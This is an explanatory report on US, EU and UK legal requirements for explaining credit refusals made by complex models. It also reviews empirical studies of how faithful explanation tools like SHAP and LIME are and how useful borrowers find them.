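The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Since 1976 it has also required lenders to explain "adverse action", which includes refusing a loan, closing an account and cutting a credit limit. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency mainly responsible for the Act, sets out the details in Regulation B and an official commentary.

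A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses, it must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't simply write that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

The CFPB's commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, in effect requires faithfulness. A lender's reasons for denying credit must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored, and it can't leave out a principal one. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily against her, the lender has to name it, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. If she passed the computer scoring but a loan officer then turned her down, the reasons must come from the officer's review.

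The legal requirement for understanding is weaker. The lender may write "length of residence" without telling the applicant that hers was too short. It therefore doesn't have to claim that a longer residence would help, and Bilodeau and colleagues proved that SHAP values can't support that kind of claim in general. But the applicant will probably infer that it would help. The commentary doesn't fix the number of reasons a lender must give, though it advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

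The law is partly meant to make explanations useful to applicants, but lenders don't have to show that their notices are useful or check whether applicants learn anything from them. The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) explains that Congress wanted applicants to be able to improve their credit or correct a lender's mistake. Congress also expected that lenders who had to explain their decisions would be less likely to discriminate.

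### The circulars on complex models

The 2022 document was a circular, a policy statement for the agencies that enforce consumer finance law. It stated that a lender can't excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by saying its model is too complicated to understand. A lender can't use a model if doing so prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons. A footnote added that explanation methods applied to a trained model only approximate it, so lenders must be able to validate their accuracy. This came close to requiring a faithfulness test, but the CFPB didn't specify one.

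Another CFPB circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), covers lenders that tick the nearest reason on a standard form. If a lender using a model rejects an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason, even if the lender considers the profession a sign of low future earnings. A lender that cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops would probably have to give details, such as the type of shop, rather than just "purchasing history".

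The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. It gave three reasons in its Federal Register notice (2025). The agency now wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It was cutting its enforcement to what the statute required, so it needed less guidance. And since guidance isn't binding, it saw no reason to keep the documents for anyone who had relied on them. The agency wrote that much of its past guidance went beyond the law, but it didn't give either circular as an example. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final".

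The withdrawal changed the legal duty very little. The circulars never created obligations of their own, and the requirement for accurate reasons comes from the Act, the regulation and the commentary. The warning about ticking the nearest box was also already in the regulation's appendix. A lender whose SHAP chart misdescribes its model is still breaking the same rule. It may be less likely to face action from the CFPB, but state attorneys general and other federal agencies can still enforce the law.

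### What the 2026 rule changed

In April 2026 the CFPB published *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule that removed the "effects test" from the regulation. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral policy that disadvantaged a protected group, unless the policy was sufficiently justified. The rule also changed the provisions on discouraging applicants and on special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. It took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

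The rule did not remove the duty to give reasons. Shanklin and colleagues note that it left the notification requirements in place, and the CFPB's summary of the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists them.

But a notice may now be less useful to an applicant who suspects discrimination. Suppose it lists a factor that is much more common in her ethnic group than in others. Before the change, she could have used that to start a claim based on the effects of the lender's policy. Under the CFPB's current reading of the Act, she would have to show that the lender treated her differently because of her ethnicity. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether this reading is right, and it has accepted effects-based claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans.

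### A procedure for picking the reasons

A lender with a complex model needs a way to decide which factors were the principal ones. Nair and colleagues, researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposed a procedure for this, which Shanklin and colleagues examined. The bank later filed a patent application for the procedure, but that doesn't show that the bank uses it in real notices.

The procedure first combines related features into factors that an applicant would recognize, such as her credit history. It then compares her risk score with that of a reference profile that the bank would approve, and divides the difference among the factors. Like SHAP, it uses Shapley values, with that single profile as the baseline. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons in the notice.

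Shanklin and colleagues prove that picking reasons this way is equivalent to picking the notice that does best on a particular faithfulness test. The test sets groups of the applicant's factors to their reference values and measures how far her score falls. A notice does well if the score tends to fall further when a group includes more of the factors the notice names. They then ask whether a lender has any legal reason to prefer this test, focusing on the choice of reference profile and the treatment of joint effects.

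The choice of reference can determine which reason comes first. Suppose each missed payment adds 1 point of risk, each year of credit history subtracts 0.2, and the bank refuses anyone who scores above 0. An applicant with two missed payments and four years of history scores 1.2.

| Reference profile | Contribution of missed payments | Contribution of short history | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
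| One missed payment, 6 years of history (just approved) | 1.0 | 0.4 | Missed payments |
| No missed payments, 20 years of history (easily approved) | 2.0 | 3.2 | Short history |

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the law supports a reference close to the standard for approval. A notice explains why the bank refused an applicant instead of approving her, and it should show her where she fell short of qualifying. One acceptable method given in the commentary is to compare her with applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark. Nair and colleagues allow such a reference, but their own example uses a profile set at a favourable value, the 75th percentile, on every feature.

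This is good support for the choice but doesn't make it compulsory. Under the commentary, a lender may also compare the applicant with the average of all applicants, or use any other method that produces substantially similar results.

### Factors that act together

The law provides less guidance when factors interact. Both methods in the commentary assume that each factor has its own score, as in a traditional points system. In a complex model, the effect of one factor can depend on another, so the lender has to decide how to divide the joint effect between them.

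Shanklin and colleagues give an example with four factors. A short credit history and high utilization (using much of one's available credit) together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Share under the Wells Fargo procedure | Fall in the score if she corrects only this factor |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
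| High utilization | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries. If the utilization figure was a reporting error, correcting it would help the applicant more than fixing either listed problem, but the notice gives her no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by the last column fails when either of two factors is enough to cause the whole penalty, because correcting one changes nothing while the other remains. Both would score zero and be left out of the notice. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the choice of method open. Dividing joint effects avoids counting them twice, while looking at single corrections serves the law's educational purpose, and the commentary doesn't settle which should count for more.

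### An accurate notice that doesn't say what to change

In the three-factor loan example, clearing C is the only single change that would reverse the refusal. But the Wells Fargo procedure gives all three factors equal shares if the reference is an approved applicant who has none of them. Since the bank can't leave out a principal reason, the safest notice lists all three.

Such a notice would be accurate and short enough to satisfy the commentary, but the applicant wouldn't learn from it that C is the problem to fix. If she can fix only one problem before she reapplies and chooses at random, she has a one in three chance of choosing C.

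A notice that listed only factors whose correction alone would have changed the decision would name just C, so she would know what to change. But A and B together add twice as much to her score as C does, and omitting them could break the rule against leaving out a principal reason. The bank could serve both purposes by listing all three factors and adding that it would have approved her without C, though the commentary doesn't require that addition.

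### Intelligible information under EU data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind certain fully automated decisions about them. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this right requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet.

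The court ruled that the company had to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data. Sending her a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. A lender therefore can't meet this duty with an explanation that is faithful but unreadable, such as a printout of several hundred decision trees. The customer must also be able to use the explanation, because its main purpose is to let her challenge the decision.

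The court suggested that it might be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. For the applicant in the three-factor example, the bank could explain that without C she would have scored 0.6 and received the loan, which the US notice does not tell her. However, the bank could also truthfully tell her that clearing A would have made no difference, which is much less helpful. The ruling leaves the bank some room to choose which change to describe.

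Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The court held that national law can't make trade secrecy a general ground for refusing access. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both parties' interests and decides how much the individual may see.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, adds separate duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness.

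Article 13 covers what a developer must give an organisation that uses its system, such as a bank. The bank must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately, with the help of clear and correct instructions. The instructions include the system's accuracy and the circumstances in which it may create risks, among other things, so much of the required information is about the system as a whole.

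Article 86 lets a person ask the bank for a clear and meaningful explanation if a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on her and she believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The bank must describe the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right, this right also covers decisions in which a loan officer had the final say.

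*XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček and colleagues) reports a dispute over whether the Act requires technical explanation methods. A bank might argue that good documentation satisfies Article 13 and that a loan officer can list the main elements of a decision without a SHAP chart. But if the officer mostly followed the model's recommendation, she probably could not identify those elements without knowing what the recommendation depended on.

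Krutský and colleagues think organisations have good reasons to use explanation methods even if the Act doesn't require them. Auditors need to understand a system to assess its risks, and a company that can trace the cause of a harm is in a better position when a court has to decide who is liable. They recommend giving the person affected an explanation that she can understand and act on. Article 86 requires an explanation she can understand, but it doesn't require advice on how to get a different decision.

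*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses it lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 13 is one of the postponed duties. The position of Article 86 is less clear, because it is in a different chapter of the Act but depends on the high-risk classification, which is part of what the EU postponed.

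### What medical-device regulators ask for

In the US, whether medical software needs a regulator's review can depend partly on whether it explains its recommendations. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software when they treat a patient.

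The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images. A model like the one in Jabbour's pneumonia experiment would therefore need review however good its heatmaps were, so the experiment doesn't directly test the exemption. But it does cast doubt on the assumption behind the exemption that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when the recommendation is wrong.

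For AI that does count as a medical device, regulators put more weight on performance. In 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration and its Canadian and British counterparts published joint principles on transparency. The agencies ask developers to communicate a device's intended use, development and performance, and its logic when available. The principles aren't binding, and a developer with good test results can follow them without explaining individual outputs, because the logic is requested only when it is available. This is close to London's view that accuracy should come before explanation.

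These rules are mainly about informing clinicians and hospitals. Patients can seldom use Article 86 of the AI Act to get an explanation of their own diagnosis either, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage but not diagnosis in general.

### When the provider has something to hide

These laws mostly let the organisation that has to explain a decision choose the explanation method. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), Bordt, Finck and colleagues argued that this is a serious problem when the organisation and the recipient have opposing interests. Different methods and settings can produce different explanations of the same decision, and there is often no agreed way to show which is right. The organisation can then pick the explanation that is hardest to contest.

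A bank could do this without lying. Suppose the applicant with two missed payments disputes one of them, and the bank would rather not discuss it. The bank can make her short credit history the main reason by choosing the reference profile with 20 years of history. It can also choose how to group features. If it treats A and B in the three-factor example as one factor, that factor gets a share of 0.6 and C gets 0.3. A notice with one reason would then leave out C, the only factor the applicant could clear on its own to reverse the refusal.

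The applicant cannot detect either choice from one letter. This especially weakens the law's protection against discrimination, because a lender with a discriminatory model has the strongest motive to look for an innocent-sounding reason.

One remedy is to give a supervisor or court access to the model, so that they can run it with each factor removed in turn and quickly discover that C was decisive. They would then be relying on their own tests and would hardly need the bank's explanation. Access therefore protects applicants without making the bank's explanations more trustworthy by themselves, although the risk of being caught might make the bank more careful. The procedure for trade secrets in the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling provides some access in individual disputes, but a judge who receives a formula may still need an expert to test it.

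Another remedy is to settle the method before anyone applies for a loan. The bank would fix its reference profile, its grouping of features and its rule for joint effects, then use them for every applicant. Shanklin and colleagues recommend that organisations report and justify such choices. Fixing the method would stop a bank from switching methods to suit each case, but it could still choose a convenient method at the start, or a convenient model from several that are equally accurate.

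A regulator could limit that freedom by setting the procedure. US law does this only in part, by requiring a lender's method to produce results similar to those of the two methods in the commentary. A supervisor would need the lender's model and data to test this, and the CFPB's decision to reduce its enforcement leaves more of that work to the states and other federal agencies.

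## Evidence from lending: supervisors, banks and borrowers

A supervisor can't tell from a bank's refusal letters whether the bank's software picked the right reasons. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, tested such software on real credit files. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, ran the project with researchers from Stanford, and its funders included JPMorgan Chase. Seven technology companies supplied tools they sell, and the researchers added open-source versions of SHAP and LIME.

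### Checking the reasons for 3,000 refusals

The files came from one of the three main US credit bureaus. The researchers selected people who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012, and trained models to predict which of them would run into serious trouble with card debt within two years. Two complex models, one made of decision trees and the other a neural network, used all 652 features. Two simpler models used a small subset. One was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability.

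The researchers counted an applicant as refused if the tree model put her chance of default above 10%. No bank had used the models to refuse these applicants. The researchers drew 3,000 of them at random, and each tool had to name the four features most responsible for each refusal. Five of the companies completed this task, making nine tools with the four open-source versions.

Nobody knew the true reasons for the refusals, so the researchers used two tests to compare the features each tool chose with four features picked at random. The neighbour test looks for another applicant with nearly the same values on the four named features and checks whether the model would accept her. If those features explain the refusal, the model should seldom accept such applicants. The perturbation test shifts the four features, where possible in the applicant's favour, and measures how far her predicted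 risk falls.

| Model | How the four features were chosen | Neighbours the model would accept | Change in predicted risk (percentage points) | Refused applicants who would now pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex | SHAP, risk-raising features only | 4% | −4 | 13% |
| Complex | LIME | 28% | +1 | 3% |
| Complex | At random | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression | SHAP, risk-raising features only | 9% | −7 | 9% |
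| Logistic regression | LIME | 18% | −12 | 16% |
| Logistic regression | At random | 27% | +1 | 2% |

On the complex models, SHAP found features that mattered and LIME did little better than chance. But SHAP worked this well only when the tool ranked features by how much they raised the applicant's risk. Two tools ranked SHAP values by size and ignored the sign. With those tools, the model would have accepted 15% to 24% of the neighbours. Suppose missed payments add 5 points to an applicant's risk, a short history adds 3 and a long-standing mortgage subtracts 6. Ranking by size puts the mortgage first, although it lowered her risk and so can't be a reason for refusing her.

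Two of the three LIME tools also ignored the sign, so the table is somewhat unfair to LIME. But this can't fully explain LIME's worse results. On the complex models, even the best LIME tool had 20% of its neighbours accepted, compared with 6% for the worst of the four SHAP tools that took the sign into account.

The faithfulness tests conflicted again on the logistic regression, with SHAP doing better on the neighbour test and LIME on the perturbation test. The neighbour test is weaker evidence about the model, because a tool can pass it by naming features that the model ignores but that correlate with the ones it uses. In the earlier example of the bank that scores customers by age, an explanation that named email provider could pass, because two applicants with the same provider would tend to get the same decision. The perturbation test would catch that mistake, but it changes features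 in isolation and so creates applicants unlike any in the data.

### How far the tools agreed

Two tools often gave different reasons for the same refusal. Two SHAP tools that took the sign into account agreed on an average of 2.4 of the four features for the logistic regression and 1.8 for the complex models. For two LIME tools, the averages were 1.1 and 0.3.

Blattner and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement between good tools on complex models disappears once related features are grouped, since one tool may name 30-day mortgage arrears and another 60-day arrears. Their results support this only for the coarsest grouping. When they sorted the features into 56 groups by type of information and type of loan, agreement between the SHAP tools rose only from 1.8 to 2.1. It reached 3.1 with four groups based on loan product, but tools can easily agree by chance when there are so few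 groups. Features that two SHAP tools named in the same position were more correlated than random pairs (0.45 on average, against 0.17), but they were far from interchangeable.

Changing the model altered the reasons even more. The tree model and the neural network were about equally accurate, but only about 1.2 of the reasons SHAP gave for an applicant were the same for both models. Caraker and colleagues would expect such differences when features are correlated, so SHAP need not be in error. Still, the reasons in the applicant's letter depend partly on which model the bank happened to choose.

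The study did not test the letters themselves. The credit bureau required the researchers to hide the names of some features, and few of the companies translate features into the phrases that applicants read. In practice, a lender has to reduce what it learned about hundreds of features to about four phrases, and this step could introduce errors.

### What the tools were good for

Banks also use these tools to look for discrimination and to monitor their models, and the results for these uses were mixed. When the researchers applied the models to data from a different period, the better tools could account for much of the change in predictions. That would help a bank's risk managers notice which inputs had shifted.

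Some tools also gave explanations faithful enough to identify features behind much of the gap in predictions between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, but these explanations were not much use for reducing it. When the researchers followed the companies' recommendations to drop a few of those features, fairness did not improve significantly, probably because a retrained model can recover much of the lost information from the hundreds of features that remain. The models also became significantly less accurate. Methods that search automatically for a fairer model, with fairness as one of the goals of training, gave much better combinations of fairness and accuracy.

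No tool was best at every task, so a bank that has validated a tool for its refusal letters can't assume it will also work for its fair-lending review.

### What supervisors require

The rules supervisors use to examine a bank's models mostly concern model risk, the danger that a bank loses money or harms customers because a model is wrong or misused. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) reviewed six sets of guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the UK and the US. They wrote the paper for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that supports financial supervisors, but the views are their own.

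Only a couple of the guidelines mention explainability by name. The others imply it by requiring boards to understand a model well enough to challenge it, developers to document its logic and assumptions, and independent validators to judge whether it is conceptually sound. It is hard to see how anyone could do this for a large neural network without some explanation of it. Riskier models get closer scrutiny, and since complexity counts towards risk, the requirements are strictest for the models that are hardest to explain. This seems appropriate, though Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call it somewhat ironic.

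The guidelines differ most on models that a bank buys from another company. In the Emirates, a bank must treat such a model as unfit for use if it doesn't fully understand it. The US guidance allows a bank to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs and watching the output) and on comparison with other models. Japan's guidance accepts validation based on the best information available. The difference matters because half of the firms in a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said they only partly understood the AI they used, owing to their reliance on outside suppliers.

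Pérez-Cruz and colleagues see mostly familiar weaknesses in current explanation methods, such as unfaithfulness, instability and misleading plausibility. They add that an explanation may not hold for a wider population, and that there is no accepted way to measure whether an explanation is correct. The FinRegLab tests partly address this last problem. Although they can't establish that a tool is right, they can show when it is no better than picking features at random, and a supervisor could reject a tool on that ground alone.

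### Trading explanations for accuracy

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want supervisors to set explainability standards according to how risky each use of a model is. A bank would have to justify a complex model by showing how much better it performs than a simpler one. Supervisors might also require several explanation methods, because a single one may not be informative enough.

Under that last proposal, supervisors would do better to require a few methods that have passed a test for the task in question. A bank that added LIME to SHAP on the complex FinRegLab models would mostly have added noise, and a bank with several conflicting explanations can choose the most convenient one.

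Their boldest suggestion is a waiver allowing a bank to use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs clearly and significantly better than simpler models. The bank would have to accept safeguards such as frequent stability tests, human oversight and automatic "circuit breakers" that stop the model in extreme conditions. For models that calculate how much capital a bank must hold, supervisors could restrict the waiver to certain kinds of loan or set a stricter minimum for the result.

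The result of the comparison depends heavily on which simple model the bank chooses. In the FinRegLab study, the tree model scored 0.87 and the logistic regression 0.82 on a measure of accuracy where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The tree model also had hundreds more features, so its higher score isn't clear evidence for complexity. A bank that wants a waiver should have to show that its model beats the best readable model it can build from the same data, which is the comparison Rudin asked for.

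Jabbour's experiment with clinicians suggests that human oversight is also a weaker safeguard than the proposal assumes. Stability tests and circuit breakers don't rely on someone noticing an error in time.

### Asking for explanations and acting on them

There is good evidence that supervisors ask for explanations. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency tells its examiners to check whether a bank's ratings of its models take explainability into account. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, looked more closely at explainability where a firm had to justify its decisions to clients, auditors or FINMA itself. FINMA's December 2024 guidance made explainability a key point for banks, according to cdbf.ch's *Explainability of an AI system*, a Swiss legal commentary. An industry survey cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues ranks explainability as the top issue in firms' discussions with supervisors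 about AI.

Evidence that explanations change what supervisors conclude is much scarcer. Such evidence would show, for instance, that a SHAP chart led an examiner to find a fault in a model, or to approve one she would otherwise have restricted. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues describe supervisors' expectations and worries but give no such case. The FinRegLab study doesn't provide one either, because no examiners took part in its tests. Supervisors generally keep examination results confidential, so cases may exist that outsiders can't see.

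Researchers could test whether explanations help examiners find faults by planting a fault in a credit model, as AuditBench did with language models, and asking examiners to find it. Half of the examiners would receive explanations, and all of them would receive test results and be able to run the model on cases of their choice. If those without explanations lacked this access, the experiment would show only that some information is better than none. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recommend training staff to understand the explanations that firms submit. An experiment like this would help a supervisor decide whether that training is more useful than training in how to test a model directly.

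### Whether borrowers notice mistakes

More is known about how the public responds to explanations of credit decisions. *Credit where credit is due* (Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) with 8,860 adults. Each participant saw five imaginary credit applications, each with the applicant's details, the decision and an explanation. Participants had to accept or challenge each decision and earned money for right answers.

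The researchers built a small decision tree from real credit files to make the five decisions. Two were correct and three were wrongful refusals. In one refusal, the algorithm used incorrect data, a debt collection account that the applicant didn't have. In another, it relied only on past debt collection and did not use the applicant's income of £180,000. In the third, it left out relevant facts, including an income of £280,000.

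The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four explanations. The "data-centric" version listed all the data available to the algorithm, where each item came from and the average among past applicants, but not how the algorithm used the data. The "features-based" version listed only the features the algorithm considered, with their importance and direction, much as a SHAP chart does. A third version combined elements of both, and a fourth added the exact rule behind the decision.

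| Share of correct judgements | Data-centric | Features-based | Combined | Combined, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five decisions | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Incorrect data | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Reliance on a single feature | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Relevant facts ignored | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |

Nearly everyone recognized the correct decisions, whichever explanation they saw. Most also caught the incorrect data, which was the easiest error to spot because participants only had to compare the data with the correct information in the applicant's profile. A real applicant can make that comparison only if the lender tells her what data it used, and a reason such as "delinquent accounts" doesn't show her which entry is wrong.

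More detail about the algorithm made people less likely to challenge bad logic. The clearest evidence comes from the last two groups, which differed only in whether they saw the rule. Adding the rule lowered the share who challenged the reliance on a single feature from 71% to 59%. The rule was also the most faithful explanation in the experiment, because it stated exactly how the algorithm had reached its decision.

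Belton and colleagues suggest that people who saw how the algorithm worked checked whether it had followed its own logic and forgot to ask whether the logic was sensible. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found something similar with apartment prices, where seeing the model's weights distracted people from an absurd estimate. Alternatively, the data-centric version may have drawn attention to the high incomes by showing every fact beside the average, including facts the algorithm had ignored. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, though the second doesn't account for the effect of the rule.

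Belton and colleagues counted a refusal as an error if it conflicted with their own prediction that the applicant would keep up her payments. But a cautious lender might reasonably refuse someone with recent debt collections despite a high income, so a participant who accepted that refusal wasn't necessarily fooled. Participants also lost nothing by challenging a decision, whereas a real applicant has to spend time on a complaint.

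The groups that made worse judgments felt better informed. Among participants given the data-centric explanation, 62% thought they had enough information and 72% were confident that they could challenge a wrong decision, compared with 74% to 78% and 76% to 78% in the other groups. The other groups had some grounds for confidence, since 83% to 85% of them could name the most important feature, compared with 67% of the data-centric group. However, they were still less likely to object when the algorithm was wrong.

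Every group in the experiment received an explanation, because the researchers thought it pointless to ask people to judge a decision they knew nothing about. The experiment therefore shows which explanations worked better than others, but not whether any worked better than a refusal with no explanation.

### Whether borrowers can act on the reasons

A refused applicant may want to know how to qualify next time. The FinRegLab perturbation test gives a first indication of her chances. Improving the four features that the best tool named got only 15% of refused applicants accepted by the complex models. For a model one of the companies built itself, the figure was over a third.

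The tools may have named the right features despite the low numbers. Many applicants were far above the 10% limit, and each feature has a small effect in a model with hundreds of them. The test also changed features separately, whereas paying off a credit card would improve an applicant's balance and her average and maximum use of credit together. But she might pay off the card with a personal loan, which would worsen another part of her file, and neither the model nor the explanation can predict whether she will.

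The researchers also asked six companies to find each refused applicant a realistic route to approval within a year. They supplied data on which features can change in that time and by how much they usually do. One company looked for approved applicants whom the refused applicant could most plausibly come to resemble. Others used algorithms that search for the smallest set of changes that would lead to approval. The companies did better on the simple models. For the complex ones, a few changes were often not enough, and the routes that worked tended to require many changes or larger ones than people normally manage. Improving groups of related features together offered a more plausible route.

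An applicant could therefore receive four accurate reasons, address all of them and be refused again. A lender could warn her of this by also telling her how far she was from approval, which it can read directly from her score.

All of this evidence comes from calculations on old files. Neither the FinRegLab study nor the FCA experiment followed real applicants after a refusal, so neither shows whether people read the reasons, believe them or can afford to act on them. A lender could find out by randomly assigning applicants to receive different versions of its refusal letter and recording how many correct an error, reapply and get approved. UK lenders have a reason to try this, because the FCA's rules require firms, where appropriate, to test whether their communications lead to good outcomes for customers. The assignment would have to be random because credit files often improve over a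 year as missed payments get older, whatever the letter said.
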